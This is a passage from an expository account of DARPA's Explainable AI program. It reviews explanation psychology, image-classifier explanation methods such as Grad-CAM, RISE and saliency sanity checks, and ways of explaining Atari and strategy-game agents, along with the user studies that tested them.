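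The program also produced too little data to validate the model. DARPA had planned to test the systems on common problems, which would have produced comparable results, but it chose a wide range of problems instead. The teams therefore ran experiments on X-rays, cooking videos, strategy games and news stories, with different measures of success. If examples helped radiologists but keywords did not help people reading news stories, a modeler could not tell whether the difference came from the explanations, the tasks or the people. Even if the team had built the model, it probably could not have validated it convincingly.

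The program produced a computational model of explanation, the Rutgers team's Bayesian teaching, but only for one narrow case. The calculation was feasible because the team limited the explanation to a few examples and the user's task to guessing a label. Even with these limits, the model worked least well when the classifier was wrong. A general model would have had to solve a much harder version of the same problem.

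The descriptive models can still predict some effects, though mostly just their direction. They imply, for example, that users who understand a system better should rely on it more appropriately, and that explanations should matter most when something surprising happens. There is some evidence for the second prediction. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments by Lamia Alam, a coauthor, with a simulated medical diagnosis system. Explanations affected users' trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis. Alam also found that reasons for individual decisions raised users' satisfaction right away, while a general account of how the system worked affected how well they thought they understood it at the end. These are users' own ratings, however, and the illusion of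 explanatory depth is a good reason not to take them as proof of understanding.

A developer can't use the models to predict how large an effect will be or which of two reasonable designs will work better. If one interface shows the analyst a heat map and another shows three similar videos, the chain from explanation to trust applies equally to both, so the developer still has to run an experiment to compare them. The models are also hard to prove wrong, because when an explanation fails, one can always say that it was not good enough or that the users were not curious.

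### Explanation as exploration

The team had no model to give developers, so it gave them a list of design principles. The central principle is that explaining is a process in which two parties reach a shared understanding, so nothing a system displays is an explanation by itself. Mueller and colleagues criticized "spoon feeding" users the output of an algorithm. They wanted developers to build explanatory systems, which combine the algorithm's output with instructions, comparisons and ways to try things out.

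Several other principles follow from the psychology. Developers should offer contrasts, since people learn what a system can do partly by seeing where it stops working. They should provide explanations when the user is surprised instead of attaching one to every output. They should combine methods, because some examples help establish a pattern, while pairs of examples help isolate a cause. They should also test the explanations with representative users doing real work, because principles that helped in one setting may fail in another.

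The team also made an eight-level "Self-explanation Scorecard," which ranks the kinds of information that help users explain a system to themselves. The right-hand column gives invented examples for a system that looks for trucks being loaded.

| Level | What the user gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Null | No explanation | The label "loading" |
| 2. Features | Parts of the input that the system analyzed | A heat map over the truck |
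| 3. Successes | Cases the system got right | Three videos correctly labeled "loading" |
| 4. Mechanisms | A general description of how it works | "It finds objects and then tracks them" |
| 5. AI reasoning | The rules or weights behind a decision | "A box disappeared into a parked truck" |
| 6. Failures | Cases the system got wrong | A person leaning on a truck, labeled "loading" |
| 7. Comparisons | Contrasts between cases | The leaning person next to a real loader |
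| 8. Diagnoses of failures | Reasons for the mistakes | "It can't see small boxes, so it guesses from posture" |

The saliency maps that many developers relied on are at the second level. The team thought that highlighting features did little to help people understand how an AI system works unless the features were shown with the system's successes and failures. It did not claim that a higher level is always more effective, and it offered no experiment that tested the order. But the scorecard gave developers a quick way to see what they had left out, which could easily include the system's failures.

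At the higher levels, users can do some of the investigating themselves. In the abduction paper, the team recommended tools that let people discover when a system works well, when it doesn't, and why. With such a tool, the analyst who suspects one camera could run the system on other videos from that camera, or cover the shadow in the parking lot and see whether the label changes. These tests come closer to answering DARPA's questions "When do you succeed?" and "When do you fail?" than an explanation of a single output.

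Exploration has drawbacks that the principles mostly leave out. An analyst with a long queue of videos may not have time for it. Whatever users happen to see first can also mislead them, as in the Dallas experiment. Someone who tries twenty videos will probably miss a failure that occurs once in a thousand. Sharing discoveries among users, as the team suggested, would help with rare failures if somebody keeps the shared notes up to date. Mueller and colleagues warned that explanation is never a "one-off" when a system keeps learning, because a weakness that users have documented may disappear after the next round of training and a new one may replace it.

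## Explaining image classifiers and visual question answering, 2016 to 2021

The Berkeley, SRI and Raytheon BBN teams all tested their explanations on visual question answering. They mostly showed users either a sentence of reasons or a heat map. Both are easy to read, but either can fit the picture and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. For example, "because it has a hull and a sail" is a plausible reason to call a picture a boat, but it is a false explanation if the network recognizes boats by the water around them. An explanation is "faithful" if it matches what the model relied on.

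### Sentences that give reasons

DARPA helped fund some of the groundwork a year before the program began. In *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016), Hendricks, Akata and colleagues trained a network to justify the species names that a classifier gave to photographs of birds. They used 11,788 photographs of 200 North American species, with five human-written sentences about each.

The writing network receives the classifier's image features and the species name, and produces a sentence one word at a time. Hendricks and colleagues wanted the sentence to mention features that are both distinctive and visible, such as a western grebe's red eye, rather than give only a description or a definition. A description, such as "a large bird with a white neck and black back in the water", is true of a western grebe but could also fit a Laysan albatross. A definition lists the typical features of a species,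 whether or not they are visible in the photograph.

To get both, they trained the network to minimize

$$L_{\text{relevance}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,p(C \mid \text{sentence})\,\bigr]$$

The first term is the network's error in predicting the words that people wrote about the photograph. The second is a reward for sentences that identify the species. This reward is the probability that a separate classifier, given only the sentence, assigns to the correct species *C*, and λ sets how much the reward counts. In an invented example, the classifier gives "white-necked raven" a probability of 0.05 for "a black bird with a black beak" and 0.40 for "a black bird with a white nape". Training then makes sentences like the one about the nape more likely.

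Two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences that five versions of the system produced for 91 photographs. The full version had an average rank of 2.78, where 1 is best and random ordering would give 3. A version that did not use the photograph and produced the same definition for every bird of a species averaged 2.92, so the experts only slightly preferred sentences adapted to the photograph.

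Hendricks and colleagues also gave the writing network false species names. When they labeled a cliff swallow as a painted bunting, a colorful species, the network described colors that were not in the photograph, so the name alone could evidently determine some of the evidence in the description.

A generated sentence may describe the bird accurately but misstate why the classifier chose its label, because the writing network learns from people's descriptions of birds and nothing in its training checks which features the classifier used. Hendricks and colleagues acknowledged this. They distinguished "introspection", which explains how the model reached its output ("because filter 2 has a high activation"), from "justification", which explains why the output fits the image. They chose justification because they expected it to be more useful to people who don't know computer vision. That choice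 is reasonable for users who want to learn about birds, but it doesn't answer the question DARPA's analyst wanted to ask, "Why did you do that?", because a justification explains only why the answer might be right.

### Pointing at the evidence

Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, built a model that also points to the part of the image that supports its answer. An early version, *Attentive Explanations* (2016), appeared five months before the program's teams started work. In one of its examples, the model answers "airport" when asked where two photographs were taken, and points to planes and trucks in one and a baggage carousel in the other.

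To train the model, the researchers paid online workers to write explanations for two data sets. VQA-X has 41,817 explanations for 32,886 pairs of questions and answers about images. The researchers favored questions that people thought a child under nine could not answer, because the answer to a question like "What is the color of the banana?" needs little explanation. They also included pairs of similar images with different answers to the same question. For example, "Is this a healthy meal?" might appear with a picture of a hot dog and a picture of vegetables. A model that has only memorized what to write about healthy meals will give a wrong reason for one of them. The other data set, ACT-X, has 54,090 explanations for 18,030 photographs of people doing 397 activities, such as mowing a lawn.

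After one part of the model answers the question, a second part combines the image, question and answer to produce an explanation. It gives a weight to each cell of a 14-by-14 grid over the image, averages the image features using these weights, and writes a sentence from the result. Displaying the weights over the image shows the user where the model is pointing. The model learned where to point because some regions helped it predict the sentences that people had written, and nobody marked the right regions for it during training.

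Park and colleagues had people compare 1,000 of the model's sentences from each data set with human-written ones, using only cases where the model's answer was right. A majority of the judges rated the model's sentence at least as good as the human one for 45% of the questions and 38% of the activities. The regions the model pointed to also agreed fairly well with those that people had marked as evidence. On VQA-X the rank correlation was 0.34, compared with 0.22 for the weights that the answering part used.

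This comparison is less favorable to the explaining part than it looks, because the answering part's weights help determine the answer, whereas the explaining part produces its own weights afterward. The explaining part may therefore identify the evidence in the image better but show less accurately how the model found its answer.

In the user test, participants saw an image, a question and the correct answer, but not the model's answer, and had to guess whether the model had been right. The model was right half the time. Participants' accuracy rose from 57.5% without an explanation to 70.0% with a sentence and pointing to parts of the image when the model answered questions about images, and from 51.5% to 80.5% when it identified activities.

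These are large effects, but the explanation often revealed the model's hidden answer. In one published example, the model wrongly answered "vacuuming" and its explanation fitted vacuuming, so a participant who knew the correct activity could easily see that the model was wrong. An analyst, by contrast, sees the system's answer but does not know the correct one.

### Heat maps from inside and outside

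Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) makes a heat map from a network's internal values. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues developed it at Virginia Tech and Georgia Tech and described it in *Grad-CAM* (2016). The Raytheon BBN team, which included Georgia Tech, adopted it.

The last convolutional layer of an image network contains many feature maps. Each is a small grid that records how strongly one kind of pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the score for a class, such as "cat", which is the rate at which the score would rise if a value in a feature map rose slightly. It averages the gradients over each map to get a weight, then adds up the weighted maps:

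$$L_{\text{cat}} = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

Here *A*ᵏ is feature map *k* and α is its weight. Suppose a whisker map has a weight of 0.5 and a wheel map has a weight of −0.2. At a position where the whisker map is 4 and the wheel map is 1, the result is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. The method sets negative results to zero because they are usually evidence for another class.

The result is a blurry patch over the cat. Selvaraju and colleagues added finer detail by multiplying the patch by the output of guided backpropagation, an older method that draws features such as stripes and ears. They called the combination Guided Grad-CAM and used it in their experiments with people. In one experiment, 43 Mechanical Turk workers looked at visualizations for images with two kinds of object and said which kind each visualization depicted. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM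 and 44% with guided backpropagation alone.

In another experiment, 54 workers compared two networks of different accuracy that had given the same correct answer. On a scale from −2 to +2, they rated the more accurate network 1.27 points more reliable with Guided Grad-CAM images and 1.00 with guided backpropagation images. They could therefore identify the better network from either kind of image, and Guided Grad-CAM added little. They saw only correct answers, so the experiment did not test whether the images help people catch mistakes.

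Selvaraju and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to find an unintended flaw, unlike the deliberately planted snow in the husky and wolf experiment. They trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses using photographs from an image search. The heat maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles, and the researchers then found that 78% of the doctors in the search results were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. Anyone who had thought to count the men and women in the training photographs would have found the same imbalance without heat maps.

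RISE makes its map without looking inside the model. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, developed it at Boston University, part of the Berkeley team, with money from the XAI program. (Petsiuk and Saenko also worked on Guided Zoom.) RISE hides random parts of an image, runs the model on what is left, and repeats this thousands of times. It then averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the model with a high score:

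$$S(p) = \frac{s_1 m_1(p) + s_2 m_2(p) + \dots + s_N m_N(p)}{q\,N}$$

*S*(*p*) is the importance of pixel *p*, and *N* is the number of masks. For each mask, *s* is the model's score for the class on the masked image, and *m*(*p*) is 1 if the mask leaves the pixel visible and 0 otherwise. Each mask leaves a given pixel visible with probability *q*.

In an invented example, a photograph of a goldfish has three parts: the head, the body and the background. Three masks each hide a different part, so each part has a 2/3 chance of being visible. The sum is divided by this chance times the number of masks, which is 2/3 × 3 = 2.

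| Mask | Head | Body | Background | Score for "goldfish" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | visible | visible | hidden | 0.9 |
| 2 | visible | hidden | visible | 0.7 |
| 3 | hidden | visible | visible | 0.2 |

The model's average score when a part is visible is (0.9 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.80 for the head, (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55 for the body, and (0.7 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.45 for the background. The background's 0.45 comes mostly from the mask that also left the head visible, so it does not mean that the model needs the background. These averages are informative only when compared with each other.

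RISE makes each mask by smoothly enlarging a 7-by-7 grid of random cells and shifting it, so that sharp edges don't distort the model's output. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that RISE's scores can be interpreted as averages exactly only if every pixel is either fully visible or fully hidden. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another. Running a network on that many masked images makes RISE slow, and some of its maps are still noisy.

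RISE works on any model that accepts an image and returns a score. One network detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The RISE map for "cow" marked the black sheep, while the map for "sheep" marked the white ones. Petsiuk and colleagues suspected that the training photographs contained few black sheep. The maps could not confirm this, but they gave developers a specific explanation to check.

### Concepts and steps inside the network

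A heat map marks a region of an image but doesn't name what the model found there. In 2017, David Bau, Bolei Zhou, Antonio Torralba and colleagues introduced network dissection, a method that tries to name it. Bau, Zhou and Torralba were at MIT, which was also part of the Raytheon BBN team.

They ran a network on images in which people had labeled the pixels that belong to a lamp, a wheel, grass and many other concepts. For each unit in the network, they marked the places where it responded most strongly and measured how well these matched each concept:

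$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels in both the unit's region and the concept's region}}{\text{pixels in either region}}$$

If a unit's strongest responses cover 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,200, and 400 pixels are in both regions, the score is 400 / 1,800, or 0.22. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if its score exceeded 0.04, a threshold low enough that a "lamp" unit may respond to many things besides lamps.

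Raytheon BBN planned to turn such labels into sentences in its Explainable Question Answering System (EQUAS). Gunning and Aha gave the example "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". This kind of explanation reflects the model's activity more closely than a justification written by a separate network, because the units for wheels and handlebars must have been active, although a unit can be active without affecting the answer.

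The following year, Bau and colleagues published GAN dissection, which tested the effect of units by changing them. A generative adversarial network (GAN) produces new images, such as scenes of churches or kitchens. When the researchers switched off units that matched trees, the trees disappeared from the generated scenes. Switching on units for doors could add a door to a building, but usually not to the sky. Changing units gives much better evidence than measuring overlap because it shows what the units do. However, the method applied to networks that create images, while an analyst's system classifies them. Bau and colleagues later showed that switching off a few units in a scene classifier could make it much worse at recognizing one kind of scene.

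Networks can also be designed with meaningful parts. Ronghang Hu and colleagues at Berkeley (2017) developed module networks that split a question into steps and assemble a small network, or module, for each step. For a question like "Is there a red ball to the left of the blue cube?", the system might use one module to find the blue cube, a second to move attention to its left, a third to look for a red ball there, and a fourth to answer yes or no. Each of the first three produces a heat map, so a user can see whether the system found the wrong cube or looked on the wrong side.

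This sequence is part of the computation that produces the answer, so it cannot be entirely made up. But each module is an opaque network, and training mostly rewards correct final answers. A module called "find" may therefore learn to do some of the next module's work, which would make its name misleading. Petsiuk and colleagues also objected that the approach ties developers to particular designs, whereas RISE can explain a model that already exists.

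### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Researchers usually score written explanations by how closely they match sentences that people wrote. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) lists five such measures for VQA-X. These measures reward plausibility, so if a model answered "yes" to the question about the healthy meal because the tablecloth was green, an explanation that accurately cited the tablecloth would score badly.

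A similar problem arises when researchers score a heat map by whether its hottest point falls on the right object. Petsiuk and colleagues pointed out that a network might recognize a car partly by the road. A faithful map would then mark the road and score lower. They proposed two tests that use only the model. The deletion test removes the map's most important pixels first and tracks the model's probability for the class. If the map is right, the probability should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. The insertion test starts with a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first. The probability should then rise quickly, so a large area is good.

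| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding a gray square over the image | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

These results are for ResNet-50, a standard image network. RISE also did best on the other network tested, though its lead over LIME on the deletion test was smaller there.

RISE has an advantage in these tests because it finds an image's important pixels by hiding parts of it, and the tests hide or reveal parts of the image. The altered images can also mislead the model. Petsiuk and colleagues noted that revealing an oval patch on a plain background might cause a classifier to label it a balloon. They used blurring in the insertion test to reduce this problem. In the deletion test they replaced the removed areas with a constant value, because a good classifier can often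 infer the content of small blurred areas from their surroundings.

Selvaraju and colleagues had run a related check on Grad-CAM. They covered patches of 2,510 images and measured how much the class score changed. These changes had a correlation of 0.254 with the Grad-CAM maps, compared with 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the alternatives. It was on this measure, but a correlation of 0.254 means the maps agreed only loosely with the direct test.

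In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps depend on the model at all. In one test, they replaced the trained network's weights with random ones. This erases what the network had learned, so an explanation of its output should look very different. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

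Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed. Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing maps to the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model. An outline of a bird looks like a convincing explanation of the label "bird" because people expect the evidence to be on the bird.

The failure of Guided Grad-CAM also affects the experiments with the 43 and 54 workers, who saw that version. They found its pictures clearer and more convincing than those of guided backpropagation, but much of the detail would have looked the same for a network that had learned nothing.

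Other methods had mixed results. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, changed a great deal. Maps that multiply the gradient by the image kept the bird's outline throughout. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) adds that the numerical measures sometimes differed for maps that looked nearly the same to a person. RISE was not in the comparison, but its maps should change when the model's outputs do, because it uses only those outputs.

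Passing the sanity check is only a minimum requirement, because a method's maps can change with the model and still mark the wrong pixels. Failing is not conclusive either, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the images. Its experiments used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images, since it marked the right object and its maps looked different from those of a random network. It may have failed the original test partly because the photographs showed a single object and little else to mark.

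### Can people predict the system?

Faithfulness matters to end users mainly because it should help them predict when the system will be right. In 2018, Arjun Chandrasekaran and colleagues, mostly at Georgia Tech, tested this for visual question answering by asking people to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly and what it would answer. Explanations, including Grad-CAM maps of the image regions that influenced the answer, did not improve people's predictions, but showing them the model's actual answer after each prediction did. This result is consistent with the psychology team's scorecard.

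SRI's results were more favorable. Its system gives written reasons and visual evidence for an answer, and users can ask it further questions. Arijit Ray and colleagues (2019) tested such explanations with a game like Twenty Questions, in which players ask the system questions to identify an image it has secretly picked. Players who received explanations with the answers found the image more often. A few correct explanations helped even when most of the answers were wrong, but explanations that players rated as incorrect or unhelpful could make them do worse than they would with no explanation.

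However, players succeed in the game by learning about the image, not by understanding the system. Suppose a player asks whether the scene is outdoors and the system answers, "Yes, because there is a tree by the road." The player can then rule out every image without a tree. This explanation would be just as useful to the player if the system's answer had actually depended on the brightness of the sky.

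Kamran Alipour and colleagues, also on the SRI team, addressed Chandrasekaran's question more directly. In a 2020 study, they asked users to predict whether the system would answer correctly, with and without explanations. Explanations improved the predictions, especially when the system was wrong. In another study that year, users ranked how competent the system was at different kinds of question. Their rankings matched its actual performance more closely for a newer system whose explanations drew on the objects it had detected in the image. Because the systems differed as well as the explanations, the explanations may not account for all of the improvement.

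Raytheon BBN's EQUAS explained its answers with stated reasons, pictures, past cases and rejected alternatives. The team found that static explanations shown alongside the answers had only limited benefits, so it turned to explanations that users could edit.

The positive results mostly come from tasks in which an explanation supplied extra evidence about the image or the answer. Participants in Park's experiment could compare an explanation with the correct answer, and Ray's players could use one as a clue. The benefit disappeared in Chandrasekaran's experiment, where people had to predict what the model would do. Alipour's first study is the main exception, but its gains were largest when the system was wrong, which is also when an odd heat map or sentence is easiest to notice. Turek reported that explanations also helped more across the program when the AI was wrong. This is more useful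 to an analyst checking one flagged video than to a test operator planning a future mission.

Vision-language models, which process images and text together, have since superseded the separate writing networks of 2016 and 2018, because the model that answers a question can now also write out its reasons. The heat-map methods have lasted better. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) presents RISE as a way to explain systems that locate objects in images. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied Adebayo's weight test to a transformer, the type of network behind most vision-language models, and its maps changed substantially, as they should. The same test is of little use for written reasons, because a language model with random weights produces gibberish, so its sentences would always change, whether or not the originals were faithful.

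## Explaining game-playing agents, 2017 to 2021

An agent's move, unlike an image classifier's answer, may depend on a reward that comes much later. In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks and scores for each brick it breaks. Strong agents often hit one part of the wall repeatedly until they dig a tunnel. The benefit comes later, when the ball gets through the tunnel and bounces between the ceiling and the top of the wall, breaking many bricks quickly.

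Many agents compare actions by their values. The value of action *a* in situation *s*, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), is the total reward the agent predicts if it takes that action and then follows its policy, usually with later rewards counting for less. This total doesn't show which rewards the agent predicts or when they would arrive. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025), Ruggeri, Russo and Inam call the loss of this timing information a key obstacle to interpreting agents.

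Heat maps showing what affects an agent's outputs are also ambiguous. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that these outputs can reflect both how good the agent's situation is and how good each action is. If hiding an enemy changes the outputs, the enemy may have made every action look worse without affecting which one the agent chose.

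### Heat maps for Atari agents

Oregon State's team started with heat maps anyway. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred a small region of the current frame and measured how much the agent's scores for its possible actions changed:

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \bigl(\pi_a(I) - \pi_a(I'_{ij})\bigr)^2$$

Here *I* is the frame, *I′* is the same frame blurred around pixel (*i*, *j*), and π is the score for action *a*. In an invented example, an agent scores "stay", "up" and "down" at 1.0, 3.0 and 0.5. Blurring the ball changes the scores to 1.5, 1.0 and 2.0, so the ball's saliency is (0.25 + 4 + 2.25) / 2 = 3.25. If blurring the scoreboard changes two scores by 0.1 each, its saliency is 0.01. The researchers preferred blurring to covering a region with a gray square, because a square adds a new shape. They made a second map in the same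 way for the agent's estimate of its future reward.

Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. From saliency maps, the researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because this opponent always behaved the same way. As the ball approached, almost nothing was salient except the agent's own paddle. After watching it play, they had thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top.

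The researchers also planted a flaw to see whether the maps would reveal it. They added pixels to the top of the screen that encoded the move an expert agent would make, and trained new agents to copy the expert. Control agents got random pixels instead. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly showed that the agents given the hints relied on them.

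Thirty-one students then watched videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without the maps and then with them. The number who correctly picked the control agent as having the more robust strategy rose from 11 to 18. The other 13 did not pick it even with the maps, although the flaw was designed to be visible. Like the husky and wolf experiment, this one had no comparison group.

The maps were probably most useful for debugging. They showed that some partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents were not tracking the ghosts they were supposed to avoid, so the researchers checked the rewards and noticed that agents received zero instead of a penalty when a ghost caught them.

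### Testing the stories behind the maps

The strongest criticism of this work was *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019), from the University of Massachusetts. The university was part of the Charles River team, but the paper credits an Air Force contract and does not mention DARPA. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about Atari agents that used saliency maps as evidence. Eight came from Greydanus and colleagues, including the account of the kill shot. Forty of the 46 claims were explanations of what the agent was doing, but only three came with further evidence. Some were too vague to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

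Atrey and colleagues wrote three testable explanations of their own. They used a version of the games that let them move objects, and checked whether the maps changed as each explanation predicted.

The tunnel's brightness on the Breakout agent's map evidently depended on where things were on the screen, not just on the tunnel. The first explanation had been that the agent learns to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright patch should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways, but it faded when the researchers moved the bricks left and grew stronger when they moved them right. The pattern also changed when they reflected the whole scene, including the ball and paddle.

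The other two explanations concerned Amidar, a game like Pac-Man. The saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent might use the score to guide its route. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, repeatedly reset it or made it random. The agent earned less reward in every case, usually because it died early, so the score pixels affected its play. But the maps looked much the same whether the agent played well or badly, so although they correctly marked the score as important, they didn't show how the agent used it.

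Enemies also seemed to get brighter on the saliency maps as they approached, which suggested that the agent was attending to nearby threats. Across 1,000 recorded frames, maps made by blurring weakly supported this, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, so something else that tends to happen when enemies are close may have produced the original pattern.

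These tests covered three explanations and two games, and used agents that Atrey and colleagues had trained themselves, so they do not refute what Greydanus and colleagues wrote about their own agents. But almost nobody in the field had been checking interpretations of heat maps, and the tests show that a plausible one can easily be wrong.

Defenders of saliency maps usually say that the maps suggest hypotheses for researchers to test, and Atrey and colleagues agreed. One of the three claims with further evidence came from Annasamy and Sycara, who suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorized positions in the maze. To test this, they put an extra pellet next to its usual path, and the agent carried on without eating it. This defense works for researchers who can alter the game, but DARPA's test operator would usually have only the map and would have to guess what it meant.

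### Reducing a policy to a few states

A heat map also leaves out the agent's memory. Many game-playing agents use a recurrent network, which carries a long list of numbers from one frame to the next. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, turned this memory into a small set of distinct states, in five steps:

1. They ran a trained agent and recorded its memory and the features it had extracted from each frame.
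2. They trained two small networks to compress these records into codes made only of −1, 0 and 1, and to reconstruct the originals from the codes.
3. They inserted the small networks into the agent, so that everything it saw or remembered passed through the codes. If it then played worse, they trained it further to match its original behavior.
4. They ran it again and listed which codes occurred and which followed which.
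5. They merged codes that had the same effect.

The result is a Moore machine, which *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) defines as having a fixed starting state, an action for each state, and a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and observation.

For Pong, merging reduced one machine from 373 states and 372 observations to 3 states and 10 observations, and it still achieved a perfect score of 21. Each observation led to the same state regardless of what came before, so the agent was not using its memory. The Freeway machine had one state and always moved up. The Bowling machine did not respond to the screen. It played a fixed opening sequence and then repeated a loop, which Koul and colleagues said was not obvious from watching it. The researchers used deterministic versions of the games, which may be why an agent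 could do well without using the screen.

Unlike most post-hoc explanations, a Moore machine can play the game itself, so researchers can check it by comparing its score with the original agent's. The scores matched or nearly matched in four of the six games, but in Breakout the original agent scored 773 and the best machine scored 423. After clearing the first wall, the machine did not press the button needed to continue, because that situation was too rare in the recordings for the codes to capture it well. This kind of error is worrying, since operators would want an explanation to cover unusual situations above all.

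The states and observations also have no names. A reader can follow the Pong diagram from observation 7 to "move up" without knowing what observation 7 looks like. Koul and colleagues left naming them to future work.

### Splitting a value into its rewards

Reward decomposition explains a choice by what the agent predicts it will gain. In 2019 Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the reward into types that people can understand. The agent learns a separate value for each type, and these add up to the ordinary value:

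$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Subtracting one action's values from another's shows the advantages and disadvantages of choosing one over the other. In an invented example, an agent in a strategy game attacks a fort instead of defending its base.

| Type of reward | Attack the fort | Defend the base | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemies destroyed | 60 | 25 | +35 |
| Enemies damaged | 30 | 15 | +15 |
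| Supplies captured | 9 | 4 | +5 |
| Damage to own units | −45 | −15 | −30 |
| Own buildings lost | −20 | −8 | −12 |
| Total | 34 | 21 | +13 |

With dozens of reward types, the full list would be too long to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore look for a "minimum sufficient explanation", the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages total 42. The largest advantage, 35, is not enough, but adding the next largest gives 50. The explanation is that the agent attacked because destroying and damaging more enemies outweighed the extra losses, with no need to mention supplies.

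This answers DARPA's question "Why not something else?" by comparing the chosen action with an alternative. It is also more faithful than an interpretation of a heat map, since the agent uses these same numbers to choose. But the numbers are predictions and can be wrong, and they do not show what on the screen led to them or when the rewards should arrive. The designer must also be able to divide the reward into meaningful types before training. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concluded that explanations based on rewards may help laypeople understand an agent, but that people need more before they can act on what they learn.

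### Experiments inside the agent

Charles River Analytics wanted explanations in terms of cause and effect. Its system, CAMEL (Causal Models to Explain Learning), starts with concepts that the user cares about, such as "an enemy is near". According to Gunning and Aha, it first identifies how the network represents each concept internally. It then adds or removes the concept in that representation, records how the output changes, and learns a probabilistic model of these effects. It presents the results as a narrative that the user can explore.

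If an Amidar agent turned back at a junction in 80% of cases when the "enemy" concept was present, and in 30% after CAMEL removed it, the narrative could include the claim that the enemy was a main cause of the turn. A heat map that marked the enemy could not support this claim. By the time Gunning and Aha described CAMEL, midway through the program, Charles River had demonstrated it on Amidar and on a pedestrian-detection network.

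CAMEL can find only the causes that the user thinks to define. Removing a concept could also put the network into a state that never occurs in real play, and its behavior there may be weak evidence of how it normally behaves. Atrey and colleagues objected to blurring parts of the screen for a similar reason, so they changed the game itself.

Carnegie Mellon's team developed agents that learn a model of their world, so that people can inspect their plans, as well as methods for explaining existing agents. One method generated plain-language descriptions of an agent from logs of its behavior. Another identified the parts of the training data that had most influenced a policy, which could help a developer correct unwanted behavior but would probably be of little use to an operator. The team tried its methods on Atari games, simulated vehicles, service robots and educational software.

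### Four kinds of explanation, no winner

Oregon State did the most to test explanations of agents on people. Its researchers wanted users to be able to judge when they would let an agent play a game for them, which is close to the decision that DARPA's test operator faces. *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the studies.

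The earliest of these studies, reported in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, had 124 participants without training in AI. They watched an agent control a tank that had to choose which of four areas to attack. One group saw no explanations, another saw saliency maps, a third saw bars for the value of each type of reward, and a fourth saw both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice before they saw it. At the end of the two-hour session, they described in writing how the agent worked, and the researchers scored these descriptions.

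Only the group with both maps and bars described the agent significantly better than the group with no explanations. The reward bars helped people predict the agent's choices more than the maps did, but results varied so much between decisions that no group was reliably best. An agent's choices may be easy to understand in some situations and hard in others, whatever explanation people are given. Participants showed no sign of improving during the session.

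The researchers suspected that people could not form a coherent understanding of the agent because it had no coherent model of the game. It had learned to predict the reward for each action, but not how the game would unfold. They built a new agent for a game they had made with StarCraft II's editor, in which two players buy units every 30 seconds. It learned to predict the next state of the game. Before each purchase, it searched a tree of its possible moves, its opponent's replies and the resulting states. The interface showed users part of this tree.

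The agent makes each decision by searching a tree of predicted states, so Dodge and colleagues called the full tree a complete explanation of the decision. The tree does fully explain the search, but it doesn't explain the output of the learned models that predict the states and judge how good the final ones are. For example, a user can see that the agent predicted too few enemy marines, but can't see why it made that prediction.

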